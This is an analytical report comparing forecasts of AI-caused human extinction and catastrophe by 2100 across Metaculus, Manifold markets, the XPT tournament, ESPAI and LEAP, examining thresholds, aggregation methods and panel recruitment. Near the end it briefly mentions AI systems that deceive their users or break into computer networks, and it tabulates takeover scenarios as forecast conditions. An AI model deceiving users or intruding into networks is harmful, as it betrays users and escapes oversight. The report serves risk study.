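In late 2025, the community prediction was 2% for AI extinction and 1% for extinction from every cause, including AI. Forecasters on the all-cause question, which is the older of the two, were aware of the risk from AI. In November 2025, the only factor listed on that question's page as affecting the outcome was the possibility of an AI smarter than humans with the goal of wiping them out.

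Rounding can't explain the difference. If Metaculus rounded both figures to the nearest whole percent, the true values could be as close as 1.5% for AI and just under 1.5% for the total, but the AI figure would still be higher. The site also shows tenths of a percent on other questions, so it may not have rounded these two.

The two figures could be consistent because the questions use different thresholds. The AI question counts any fall in the population below 5,000, while the older one requires everyone to be dead. A forecaster could reasonably answer 2% to the first and 1% to the second if they thought at least half of such collapses would leave a few survivors who lasted until 2100. This seems optimistic for a few thousand scattered people, especially if whatever killed the others was still around.

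A third question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), makes the threshold explanation harder to accept. It has the stricter threshold, but in October 2025 it also stood at 2%, with 142 forecasters. If AGI is more likely than not to arrive by 2095, and the 2% applies whenever it arrives, the probability of extinction by 2100 must be above 1%. Metaculus users expect powerful AI much sooner than 2095. The site's median date for AI that can do all economically valuable work, cited in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), was 2032 as of April 2026.

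Stale forecasts aren't a good explanation either, at least for the AI question. That question gained 32 forecasters between January and October 2025, so the eleven newest forecasts, which had over half the weight, must all have been made after the January reading. On the older question, the earlier half of the 1,700 forecasts has less than 0.001% of the total weight. Forecasts from 2017 or 2018 could hold the figure down only if very few people had forecast since.

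The most likely reason is that mostly different people answered the two questions. At most 76 of the older question's roughly 1,700 forecasters can also have answered the AI one. People who seek out a question on AI extinction are probably more worried about AI than people who come across the site's best-known question on extinction. Even without this difference, the AI figure depends on so few people that a handful of newcomers could have raised it from 1% to 2%. Naming AI may also have raised the answers, since the researchers in ESPAI gave a higher median when the question named a specific cause.

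Metaculus could test this by calculating the medians for only the people who answered both questions. If that group's median were also higher for AI than for all causes, the explanation would have to be the questions' thresholds or forecasters' carelessness. Until someone does this, a gap between 1% and 2% is too small to support any conclusion about what Metaculus users believe.

Larger contradictions have appeared before. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post written after the XPT, put Metaculus' figure for extinction by 2100 at 0.3%, while the Ragnarök questions implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. Losing 95% of today's population would leave about 400 million people alive, so both figures could be right, but only if about one in forty such disasters led to extinction. In late 2025, 44 Metaculus users answering a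 separate question gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million.

### The 5% figure from March 2026

Growiec and Prettner, two economists who argue that even a small chance of AI catastrophe justifies heavy spending on safety, report that Metaculus's estimate for "human extinction (or almost extinction)" by 2100 was 5% as of March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. This is five times the 1% from November, but the difference may not mean that forecasters became more worried in those four months.

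The 5% combines forecasts from several questions. Growiec and Prettner took it from Possible Worlds Tree, a website that draws humanity's possible futures as branches, with probabilities from the Ragnarök questions. For each kind of disaster, such as AI or climate change, one can multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that this kind of disaster would be the cause and the chance that it would kill at least 95% of humanity. Adding up the results gives the total.

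"Almost extinction" here means losing 95% of the population. That would leave 400 million survivors, while this report's limit for AI extinction is 5,000. Growiec and Prettner also call the 5% a "mean estimate", but it is based on community predictions, which are medians.

The other readings provide a rough check on AI's share. If the chance of a catastrophe was still about 35% in March 2026, and the chance that AI would be the cause was about 26%, the last step must have been about a third to give 3 percentage points. That would be a rise from 22% in August 2025, well within the question's past range.

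The 5% and 1% forecasts are compatible. A 5% chance of losing 95% of humanity, multiplied by a 22% chance that extinction follows, gives about a 1.1% chance of extinction. This calculation combines forecasts from different months and does not account for the last survivors possibly dying after 2100, but it does not suggest that forecasters suddenly became more alarmed.

Figures from conditional questions are easy to misreport because the condition gets lost. Arepo's notes from March 2024 list a probability of about 48% that AGI is developed by 2100 and kills more than 95% of humans, but only a 36% chance that the population will fall by even 10% in any five-year period. These figures can't both be right unless AGI killed people very slowly. The 48% was presumably the probability of such a disaster if something else happened first.

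### Who forecasts on these questions

Metaculus is open to anyone, but it describes its community as often inspired by altruistic causes and lists AI and effective altruism among its main subjects. One of its founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of AI and other powerful technologies. Many users have therefore probably encountered the arguments for AI risk before, as many of the XPT's experts had. This doesn't show how many of the 76 forecasters came from that background, or how many work on AI.

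The 76 forecasters didn't need a good forecasting record either. For some paid projects, Metaculus hires "Pro Forecasters", who must rank among its most accurate users and have forecast on at least 75 questions with known outcomes. The community prediction gives them no extra weight, so a newcomer's forecast from today counts for more than an expert forecaster's from last month.

Until November 2024, Metaculus also calculated the Metaculus Prediction, which adjusted for users' records. On questions that resolved in 2021, the adjustment made almost no difference to accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108 for the community prediction. It made a large difference to the forecasts on the Ragnarök questions. The forum post about contradictions gives an adjusted probability of 3.66% for a 95% fall in population, compared with 12.16% from the community prediction. Users with better records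 may have been less worried, or the model may have corrected for a tendency to overestimate unlikely events. The 2021 scores can't show which estimate of a population collapse was more accurate.

Some people who know Metaculus well warn against relying on its long-range questions. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quoted a Metaculus user's half-joking advice to enter the lowest possible probability of extinction, since nobody would care about the score if humanity died out. The commenter suspected that some forecasters took this seriously, or were flippant about such questions for other reasons, and advised readers to give other sources more weight. Growiec and Prettner repeat a similar warning from Possible Worlds Tree.

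Forecasters who followed the joke strategy cannot have had more than half the weight on the question about extinction from any cause, because the community prediction would then have been 0.1%, the lowest value allowed, instead of 1%. The median limits the effect of such answers, and of the very high ones behind the 19.1% mean on lbiii's question, only while they have less than half the weight. On that question, eleven recent forecasts are enough to reach half.

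## Manifold markets on AI and extinction

Manifold's price for AI wiping out humanity by 2100 was 14% in June 2026, far above the 2% on Metaculus. One person with enough play money can set a price on Manifold, while the Metaculus figure depends on a handful of people.

### How trades become a price

Manifold users spend the site's currency, mana (M), on YES or NO shares in yes-or-no questions. A share in the correct answer pays M1 when the question resolves, and a share in the wrong answer pays nothing. If YES shares cost M0.14, the site displays a 14% chance. Manifold's FAQ gives the usual argument for trusting such prices: anyone who thinks the price is too low can expect to profit by buying YES, which pushes the price up.

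Buyers don't need to find a seller. They trade with an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of YES and NO shares. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* explains the rule it follows, and according to a post on Manifold (2025), yes-or-no markets still used this system in October 2025. In the simplest case, the program keeps the number of YES shares multiplied by the number of NO shares constant, and the price of YES is the NO shares' fraction of the whole pool. (The full rule also takes account of the starting probability chosen by the market's creator.)

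Docs.rs, a site that hosts programming documentation, gives a small example. The pool holds 3 YES and 2 NO shares, so the product is 6 and the price is 2/5, or 40%. A trader spends M1 on YES. The program converts this into one new share of each kind, bringing the pool to 4 YES and 3 NO, then gives the trader two YES shares to return the product to 6. The pool now holds 2 YES and 3 NO, and the price is 60%. If the pool were a hundred times larger, the same M1 would move the price only from 40% to about 40.2%. Traders call the size of the pool *liquidity*.

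### Five opinions and three prices

Suppose the five people from the earlier example, who put the risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 90%, find a market priced at 10%. Its pool holds 900 YES and 100 NO shares. The trader who puts the risk at 90% spends M200 on YES, which buys 800 shares and raises the price to 50%.

If the other four do nothing, the price stays at 50%. If each of them spends M50 on NO, it falls to about 26%, and if each spends M150, it returns to 10%. Nobody's opinion changes across these cases, and none of the prices matches the median opinion of 1% or the mean of 19.3%.

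The four skeptics needed M600 to undo a bet of M200. When a price is low, NO shares are expensive and offer little profit. At a price of 10%, a skeptic risks M90 to win M10, and on a question about 2100 that profit could be more than 70 years away. To make such bets less of a burden, Manifold lends traders 2% of their outstanding stake every day, according to its FAQ, and they repay the loans when they sell or the question resolves. A M1,000 bet would free up about M867 within 100 days, though the potential profit would stay the same.

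### The prices for 2030 and 2100

The market "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100", created by the user James Dillard, stood at 14% in June 2026 and had 814 traders, according to the listing of Dillard's markets in *Manifold Creator*. Its trading volume was more than 20 times that of Dillard's next most popular market, on the 2026 NBA championship. It had many traders for a question about extinction, more than ten times the number of forecasters on the matching Metaculus question.

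*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, an online comparison of forecasts from about early 2025, lists two Manifold markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. One, created by the user Martin Randall, stood at 5%. The other, created by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction by AI highly likely, stood at 13%.

Nobody could collect on a correct YES bet in Yudkowsky's market, because humanity would be dead. This should push the price down, so Yudkowsky arranged for the market to be canceled in 2027 without an answer. Until then, someone who buys YES at 13% can sell at a profit if the price rises. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* describes this as cashing out, but under the rules in Manifold's FAQ, canceling a market also takes back any profit from earlier sales, so traders gain only extra mana to bet with in the meantime. They are also betting on how other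 traders' opinions will change over the next year or two, which is different from whether AI will kill everyone by 2030.

The design may explain some of the gap between 5% and 13%. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* suggests another reason, which is that people who share Yudkowsky's views are more likely to come across his market. They may know more about the risk than other traders or simply be more pessimistic, and the prices can't show which.

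The prices for later dates are oddly flat. In early 2025, the markets on AI wiping out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% or 13%. Combined with Randall's 5% for 2030, this would mean a further risk of 7 or 8 percentage points by 2060 and almost none in the 90 years after that. Combined with Yudkowsky's 13%, it would mean no further risk after 2030. Traders probably carry roughly the same number from one market to the next because they would gain so little by working out the differences. The flat prices could also reflect some people's belief that humanity will either die soon after powerful AI arrives or be safe for good.

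Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* covers every cause of extinction, but its creator, a user called jack, noticed that it was trading below Randall's market on AI alone. Jack wasn't surprised, and blamed the poor incentives and people's tendency to find a specific story more likely than a general one. Metaculus later had a similar contradiction, with a higher figure for AI than for all causes together.

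In the same discussion, apparently in 2023, jack argued that a price of 14% was not absurd by multiplying Metaculus forecasts. These were a 50% chance of an early form of AGI by the start of 2027, a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years of that, a 50% chance that the change would go badly, then a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity, and a 40% chance that extinction would follow. The product is 3.6%, but jack argued that the true figure was much higher because the steps are correlated. They probably are, but the correlations would have to raise the result almost fourfold to reach 14%, and jack gave no reason to expect an effect that large.

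### The market that uses the XPT's threshold

One Manifold market has the same wording as lbiii's Metaculus question. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's project on conditional trees and has a separate price for each of eight conditions. The table shows the prices in May 2026.

| Event | Extinction risk if it happens | Extinction risk if it doesn't |
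|---|---|---|
| AI takes over administrative power before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| An AI system is shut down for power-seeking before 2050 | 45% | 13% |

The other two conditions both assume an AI catastrophe before 2050. The price was 66% if the response is insufficient and 4% otherwise.

The institute hoped to see whether Manifold users would agree with the forecasters in its study. Only two people had traded, and their bets apparently totaled M230, less than a quarter of the M1,000 that Manifold was offering new users. The 66% may reflect only a single small bet.

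The prices are also hard to reconcile with each other. The overall risk of extinction has to lie between the risk if an event happens and the risk if it doesn't, so the revenue prices imply an overall risk between 5% and 13%, and the shutdown prices imply one between 13% and 45%. Only 13% fits both, and only if it is certain that revenue will keep doubling and that no AI system will be shut down for seeking power before 2050. In a busy market, traders who noticed the mismatch would have a reason to bet against it, but two people with little at stake may never have compared the rows.

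Thin trading causes the same problem in markets on smaller disasters. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* found a price of 56% on AI killing at least 10,000 people before 2029 and 55% on AI killing at least 1,000, although the first event can't happen without the second. Each market had fewer than 15 traders. In March 2025, Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5% with seven traders. This market had the same price as Randall's market on everyone dying, though it also covers disasters that most people would survive.

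### A poll of the survivors

Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* is meant to get around the payout problem by asking about expert opinion. Its creator promises to poll experts in 2100, including philosophers, superforecasters and any superintelligences. The poll would ask what probability people should have given in 2023 to smarter-than-human AI causing human extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. The market stood at 38% in September 2025, with 17 traders.

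Someone who thinks the danger is great can win this bet even if humanity survives the century, as long as the experts conclude that it was lucky. Manifold's rules allow a market to resolve to a percentage, and this one presumably resolves to the percentage the experts choose. If they choose 30%, each YES share would pay M0.30.

The experts will know how things turned out, which could skew their answers. Suppose the evidence in 2023 left it equally likely that the true risk was 10% or 90%, so that the right estimate at the time was 50%. Humanity is nine times as likely to survive if the risk is 10%, so the risk was low in 90% of the futures with survivors. Experts who judge strictly by the evidence of 2023 will answer 50%, but if they report how dangerous AI proved to be, their answers will average 18% across those futures.

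One commenter predicted that this hindsight bias would be enormous. Another replied that people have estimated the risk of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis without much of it. Traders have to guess how biased future experts will be, and most of those experts haven't been born yet. The 38% can't serve as a probability of AI extinction, because it forecasts expert opinion in a world that survived and also covers fates worse than extinction.

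A market on researchers' opinions can resolve much sooner than one on extinction itself. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* is about whether the median answer to that question in the next ESPAI survey will exceed 5%. The price was 69% in May 2026, with 49 traders. This is a bold forecast, since the median was 5% in all three published rounds. AI Impacts can settle it by releasing new results. Like the XPT's reciprocal scoring, the market rewards people for predicting a group's answer.

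### Opinion polls with stakes

Some Manifold users don't regard the extinction prices as forecasts. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called many such markets "mana-weighted polls", because YES holders can't benefit from being right. A commenter on *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS* argued that the price on extinction before 2030 can't represent traders' average belief. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* suggested replacing the "tired" markets on AI wiping out humanity with markets on smaller disasters.

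The comparison with a poll seems right. If traders cared only about the final payout, nobody would buy YES and the price would be near zero. It was 14% because people kept buying shares they could never collect on. Some may hope to sell at a higher price later, and others may want to put their opinion on record or enjoy the game. According to Manifold's FAQ, play-money traders compete for prestige and a sense of progress, and a bet on extinction can offer both long before 2100. Unlike a poll, though, the market gives more weight to people who have more mana or a stronger wish to spend it on this question.

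Manifold's general record doesn't help much in judging its extinction forecasts. Manifold says its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. That is impressive for elections, but 4 points is more than the gap between the AI extinction forecasts of the XPT's superforecasters and its AI experts. The record also comes from questions that have resolved, most of which had ordinary payouts. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* was written by someone who normally believes whatever Manifold or Metaculus shows but made an exception for extinction.

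The better case for reading the prices is that changes in them may be informative even if their level isn't. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?*, an essay by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, lists interpreting the news among the uses of prediction markets. When the Strait of Hormuz closed during the 2026 Iran war, the forecast chance of an American recession rose from about 25% to 35%, which gave readers an idea of how much the closure mattered. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* makes the same argument about AI. If governments signed a treaty and the price of extinction fell, that would suggest the treaty had helped.

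This could work only in a market with enough traders, since a jump in a thin market may reflect just one person's trades. Even the 2100 price has moved little so far. It was 12% or 13% in early 2025 and 14% in June 2026, although LEAP's experts and superforecasters came to expect faster AI progress over much of the same period. Perhaps traders thought that faster progress hardly affected the risk. They may also have seen little reason to revisit a bet that won't resolve until 2100.

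### Which price to compare

Dillard's 14% is the only Manifold price that can reasonably be compared with the XPT and Metaculus figures. The market has the right cause and end date, a recent price, and hundreds of traders. "Wipe out humanity" is presumably a slightly stricter condition than the population falling below 5,000, but the difference should be small. The conditional market matches the XPT's definition exactly but has only two traders. The two prices for 2030 differ by more than a factor of two, even though they are for practically the same event.

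The 14% should still be labeled as a market price. The median trader on that market could believe the probability is 2% or 30%, and Manifold could find out by asking the 814 people for their own estimates.

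## Comparing answers to the same question

The claim that prediction sites fall between superforecasters and experts usually rests on the XPT, where superforecasters gave AI extinction by 2100 a 0.38% chance and experts gave it 3%, compared with 2% on Metaculus. Some people use the surveyed researchers' 5% as the upper figure instead. Others switch to forecasts of AI catastrophe, or of extinction from any cause, without noticing that these are different events. The claim is true for only some of these events.

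### Five tests

Two forecasts match only if they cover the same outcome, cause and end date. Ranking two groups fairly also requires that they answered at about the same time and that their published figures use the same summary statistic. Several familiar comparisons fail at least one of these five tests.

Similar forecasts of "catastrophe" often refer to different outcomes. The XPT experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as more than 800 million deaths. The University of Queensland (2026) reported on a study in which experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes if nobody acts to reduce them over the next five years. That study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

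Hadshar's table of other people's forecasts lists the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of about 14% in the same row as the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI catastrophe. Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities to get the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause roughly $1 trillion of damage, whether or not anyone dies. The same table lists Toby Ord's 10% in the row for AI extinction, although Ord was estimating the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential by 2120, which could happen without extinction. Hadshar's footnotes explain these differences, which don't show in the numbers alone.

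Forecasts of extinction caused by AI are hard to compare because the questions define the cause differently. According to a note by McCaslin and colleagues, the XPT attributed extinction to AI if AI was the direct or proximate cause of the deaths. This included events that would have been extremely unlikely without substantial involvement of AI in the preceding year. If terrorists used AI to design a virus and released it six months later, the deaths would count, but it is less clear whether they would count if the terrorists stored the virus for two years first. Metaculus' Ragnarök series uses the narrower term "failure-mode", which seems to exclude both cases.

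Using the mean instead of the median can be enough to reverse a ranking. When lbiii's question on AI extinction had a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%, the crowd's median was below the forecast of the XPT's AI experts, but its mean was more than six times theirs. The choice matters much less for probabilities nearer 50%. In about September 2024, Metaculus' question on whether AI would cause a global catastrophe had a median of 35% and a mean of 40.2%.

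### The researchers' 5%

ESPAI's 5% covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and most versions of the question have no end date. Both differences probably make the figure too high as an estimate of AI extinction by 2100, though the similar answers to the 100-year version suggest that the missing deadline matters less than the broader outcome.

In the version about "extremely bad" outcomes, the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist should also raise the answers. Asking about literal extinction, a stricter outcome than a population below 5,000, should lower them, but that effect is tiny compared with the effect of including disempowerment.

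Grace and colleagues ran the 2022 round of the survey from June 12 to August 3, while the XPT was under way, and the median for extinction or disempowerment was already 5%. The XPT's AI experts and the surveyed researchers therefore gave different figures in the same summer, before ChatGPT was released, so timing doesn't explain the difference.

It is unknown how far below 5% the researchers' figure for extinction alone would be. If extinction made up two-fifths of the median researcher's 5%, the figure would be 2%, the same as on Metaculus. If the share were smaller, Metaculus forecasters would be more worried about AI extinction than the researchers. AI Impacts says there is some evidence that the share is low. It is therefore quite possible that the Metaculus forecast is higher than those of both superforecasters and AI researchers, which the usual comparison of 0.38%, 2% and 5% hides.

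### The matched table

The XPT and Metaculus forecasts can be matched, at least roughly, for four events.

| Event by 2100 | XPT superforecasters | Metaculus | XPT experts | Position of Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 2% | 3% | Between the groups |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 1% | 6% | Level with superforecasters |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | about 9.5% | 12% | Between the groups |
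| Catastrophe from any cause | about 9% | 35% | 20% | Above both groups |

The XPT figures date from October 2022 and the Metaculus figures from October and November 2025. In the expert column, the rows on AI show forecasts from the 29 or 30 AI experts, while the rows on all causes show forecasts from experts in every field in the tournament, including specialists in nuclear weapons and pathogens.

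Metaculus's forecasts on both AI questions fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and are closer to the experts'. Its 2% for AI extinction is more than five times the superforecasters' median and two-thirds of the experts'. For extinction from any cause, its forecast matches the superforecasters' and is far below the experts'. For catastrophe from any cause, its forecast is nearly four times the superforecasters' and almost twice the experts'.

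Differences in wording affect the all-cause rows most. If jzima's extinction question used the XPT's 5,000-person threshold, the crowd's answer might be a little above 1%. Rounding also makes the tie less certain.

Tamay's catastrophe question on Metaculus requires a somewhat deadlier event than the XPT's, yet the Metaculus crowd considers it much more likely than either XPT group did. Tamay's question asks about a net fall in population of 10% in five years, so births offset deaths. The world's population is growing by roughly 70 million a year, and if births carried on as normal, an event today would have to kill about 14% of humanity to produce that fall. Births would probably drop in such a disaster, though, and the effect will shrink as population growth slows.

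The result for all-cause catastrophe also depends on how Metaculus combines its forecasts. In September 2023, when the site still calculated figures adjusted for users' track records, its adjusted probabilities of catastrophe from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other causes added up to about 12.7%, between the superforecasters' 9% and the experts' 20%. The 35% figure comes from a different date as well as a different method, so the adjustment may not explain the whole difference.

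### Where the 9.5% comes from

The table's figure for AI catastrophe is the product of two Metaculus forecasts:

P(AI catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause | catastrophe) = 35% × 27% ≈ 9.5%.

This is the definition of conditional probability for a single forecaster who expects at most one catastrophe. For a crowd it is an approximation, because each figure is a median and the groups answering the two questions did not fully overlap. Forecasts also varied widely, with the middle half at earlier readings ranging from 10% to 60% on Tamay's question about catastrophe and from 10% to about 67% on Metaculus' question about AI's share.

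The crowd's median probability of a catastrophe and its median estimate of AI's share of that risk don't determine its median probability of an AI catastrophe. Suppose three users put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, 35% and 60%. If they put AI's share at 27%, 10% and 67% respectively, their probabilities of an AI catastrophe are 2.7%, 3.5% and 40%, with a median of 3.5%. If they instead put AI's share at 10%, 67% and 27%, the probabilities are 1%, 23% and 16%, with a median of 16%. The medians for catastrophe and AI's share are 35% and 27% in both cases. The crowd's real median for AI catastrophe could therefore be close to the superforecasters' 2.13% or above the experts' 12%.

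The calculation also assumes that the forecasts of AI's share are consistent with those for other causes. At one point the Ragnarök forecasts for the different causes added up to about 150%. Some overlap is reasonable, since AI could help to start a nuclear war. But if all the forecasts were scaled down proportionally to total 100%, AI's share would fall from 27% to 18%, and the probability of AI catastrophe would be 6.3%.

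The possibility of more than one catastrophe, by contrast, makes the crowd's figure lower than it would be under the XPT's rules. If a nuclear war killed a tenth of humanity in 2040 and an AI system did the same in 2080, a question about the cause of "a global catastrophe" might resolve on the war alone. The narrower definition of AI as a cause and the subtraction of births also lower the figure. The net effect of these adjustments can't be calculated, so 9.5% is best read as roughly 10%.

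The combined estimate has been fairly steady. The forecasts from October 2024 give 30% × 37%, or about 11%. By June 2026, the forecast of AI's share had fallen to 25%, which gives 8.75% if the forecast of catastrophe was still 35%. All of these estimates are between those of the two XPT groups.

Hadshar's write-up of the XPT gives a much lower Metaculus figure for AI catastrophe, 3.99%. It too refers to a population fall of more than 10% caused by an AI failure-mode, so a different outcome can't explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that the 3.99% includes Metaculus' adjustment for forecasters' track records, since it falls between the adjusted figures for June 2022 (3.06%) and September 2023 (6.16%). Metaculus stopped making the adjustment in 2024, so nobody can update the 3.99% by the same method.

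The 9.5% is more comparable to the XPT's figures, because the tournament's medians also gave nobody extra weight for past accuracy. A reader who wants the site's best guess rather than a summary of its users' opinions might prefer the adjusted figure, which still falls between the XPT groups but much nearer to the superforecasters.

The superforecasters' median for AI catastrophe was about 24% of their median for all catastrophes, and the Metaculus crowd gives AI a similar share, 27%. The crowd's figure for AI catastrophe is more than four times the superforecasters' mainly because the crowd expects far more catastrophes of every kind. Its "in between" position on this question is therefore weak evidence of how Metaculus users see AI in particular.

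### A check on the 2%

The Ragnarök forecasts also give an estimate of the crowd's probability of AI extinction. With 309 forecasters, Metaculus gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill at least 95% of humanity. Multiplying this by the 9.5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 gives a 2.8% chance of such a loss. This is above the direct question's 2% for extinction, as expected, since losses of at least 95% include extinction.

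Including the crowd's 22% chance that extinction would follow such a collapse lowers the probability of AI extinction to about 0.6%. This estimate is rough because the 22% covers all causes and comes from just 44 forecasters. Like the direct 2% estimate, it falls between the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the XPT experts' 3%, but it is close to the superforecasters' figure.

Hadshar's Metaculus figure of 1.9% in the row for AI extinction also calls for caution. It refers to a population loss of more than 95%, which could leave up to 400 million survivors, so it is not an earlier version of lbiii's 2% for extinction.

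Manifold's 14% probability that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 is more than four times the XPT experts' median, although a market price and a median are different summary statistics. Metaculus falls between the superforecasters and the experts on AI extinction, but Manifold is above both, so the Metaculus result doesn't hold for prediction platforms in general.

### Which experts?

Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ between expert panels. The XPT's AI experts gave a 12% chance by 2100. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's newer LEAP panel gave a median of 5% overall, ranging from 2% under slow AI progress to 10% under rapid progress.

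The lower estimates in LEAP are surprising because AI had advanced faster than most forecasters expected between the two studies, and LEAP's experts themselves think that faster progress raises the risk. Wording may explain a little of the difference. LEAP's question concerned a catastrophe "directly caused" by AI, while the XPT's rules also covered catastrophes in which AI played an indirect but necessary part. Yet LEAP's experts also gave lower estimates for catastrophe from any cause, where the definition of an AI cause is irrelevant. They gave 10%, compared with 20% among the XPT's experts from all fields and 9% among its superforecasters.

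The two expert groups agree much more closely about the near future. The median forecast for AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.3% among LEAP's experts and 0.35% among the XPT's. LEAP's experts answered about four and a half years before 2030 and the XPT's eight years before, so LEAP's experts implied a higher risk per year for the rest of this decade. For 2050, the medians were 2% in LEAP and 5% in the XPT, and almost all of that gap comes from the years after 2030.

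The most obvious difference between the panels is recruitment. The XPT's experts applied to join, while LEAP's organizers invited most of theirs from prepared lists. The difference in their forecasts is consistent with the XPT having attracted unusually worried experts, but it doesn't prove this, because the panels also answered in different years, and LEAP's experts spent minutes on each question while the XPT's had months.

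Another of the institute's studies, which overlapped in time with the XPT, shows how much recruitment could affect forecasts. For the conditional trees project, McCaslin and colleagues found their 21 experts through recommendations from funders and their own contacts, and didn't expect them to be representative. Thirteen of the 21 put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The median was therefore above 10%, more than three times the 3% from the XPT's AI experts for the same event.

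"The expert view" of AI risk is therefore a poor name for any of these numbers. It could mean 3% or more than 10% for AI extinction by 2100, and 5% or 12% for AI catastrophe, depending on whom the organizers approached and who agreed to take part. People who work on preventing AI disasters and a group that includes labor economists can both reasonably be called experts, but they know different things, and neither group is a sample of a larger population that knows the answer.

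If LEAP's experts are used as the upper group, the claim that platforms fall in between no longer holds for Metaculus on AI catastrophe, because its forecast of about 9% is well above the experts' 5%. This comparison is also much closer in time, since LEAP's survey and the latest Metaculus reading of AI's share both date from mid-2026. LEAP hasn't published a forecast of extinction, so the same comparison can't be made for the row where the XPT and Metaculus match best.

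### Three years apart

The XPT closed in October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and the Metaculus figures in the table date from three years later. If everyone became more worried during that time, the Metaculus forecasts would be higher than the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts even if the two groups had agreed at every point.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that both XPT groups underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to suspect some effect of this kind. People who learn that AI is advancing faster than they thought may well raise their estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100, since dangerous systems have more time to appear.

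The XPT's follow-up survey gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. If events since 2022 had made every superforecaster certain of AGI by 2070 without changing their other beliefs, their median would be about 1%, the figure they gave for extinction assuming AGI by that date. This is still half of Metaculus' 2%, and the crowd would still be between the groups.

Recent progress could also have changed what forecasters believe about AGI itself, for instance by showing them AI systems that deceive their users or break into computer networks. In that case 1% wouldn't be a ceiling. The only direct evidence is the adversarial collaboration of spring 2023, in which the skeptics, most of them superforecasters, barely changed their forecasts. But the organizers had chosen them for their skepticism, and much has happened since. The result is therefore modest evidence that superforecasters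 in general wouldn't have changed their forecasts.

In June 2022, the month the XPT began, Metaculus's track-record-adjusted forecast for AI catastrophe was 3.06%, already between the superforecasters' 2.13% and the AI experts' 12%. The later date of today's readings therefore doesn't explain why the crowd first fell between the two groups. It may have changed where the crowd falls within that range, since the adjusted figure roughly doubled over the following 15 months. The same check isn't possible for AI extinction because lbiii's question opened only in August 2024.

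### The comparison that holds up best

The most defensible comparison is between the XPT's forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 and lbiii's Metaculus question. This comparison clearly fails only the test on timing. The outcome, cause and end date are the same, and both figures are medians, although Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight. The similarity is deliberate, as the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Metaculus series containing the question and, according to McCaslin and colleagues, wanted to compare the site's users with the people in its own study.

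There is fairly good evidence that the Metaculus crowd is more worried about AI extinction than the XPT's superforecasters were. The crowd's median was 1.0% in January 2025 and 2% in October, both above the superforecasters' median. That median is based on 88 answers, so a few unusual people couldn't have moved it far. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results noted that, for extinction from any cause, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median was only twice the lower end. If the interval for AI extinction were similarly narrow, chance differences in who took part would be unlikely to explain a fivefold gap.

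Whether the crowd is *less* worried than AI experts is much less certain. The gap between the crowd's 2% and the experts' 3% is based on just 76 Metaculus users and 29 experts. In Hadshar's figures for the follow-up survey, the 21 AI experts who took part had a median of 2% on the original extinction question, the same as Metaculus, so leaving out eight people removed the difference. A handful of new Metaculus forecasts could also remove it, or push the crowd above the experts.

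Metaculus users who forecast on AI extinction give it a higher probability (2%) than superforecasters did in a 2022 tournament (0.38%). Their estimate is of about the same order of magnitude as that of the AI experts in the tournament (3%). This doesn't show that crowds in general make forecasts midway between cautious and alarmed ones, and it gives no reason to think that 2% is more accurate than 0.38% or 3%.

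## Why platform figures often fall between the other groups

The median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 2% among Metaculus users, between the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. The open crowd on Metaculus may have heard both groups' arguments and settled on a sensible compromise, but several other mechanisms would also produce an intermediate forecast, even if no user had read anything by either group.

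### A crowd that contains both groups

If some Metaculus users forecast like superforecasters and the rest like the XPT's AI experts, the crowd's median must lie between the two groups' medians, 0.38% and 3%. This is because at most half of each group answers below the lower median and at most half answers above the higher one.

Where it lands depends mainly on the mix. Assume that the answers in each group are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2 natural-log units. About two-thirds of each group then answers within a factor of 7.4 of its median, which for superforecasters means between 0.05% and 2.8%. If a fraction *w* of the crowd is expert-like, the crowd's median *m*, in percent, satisfies

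w × Φ((ln m − ln 3) / 2) + (1 − w) × Φ((ln m − ln 0.38) / 2) = 1/2,

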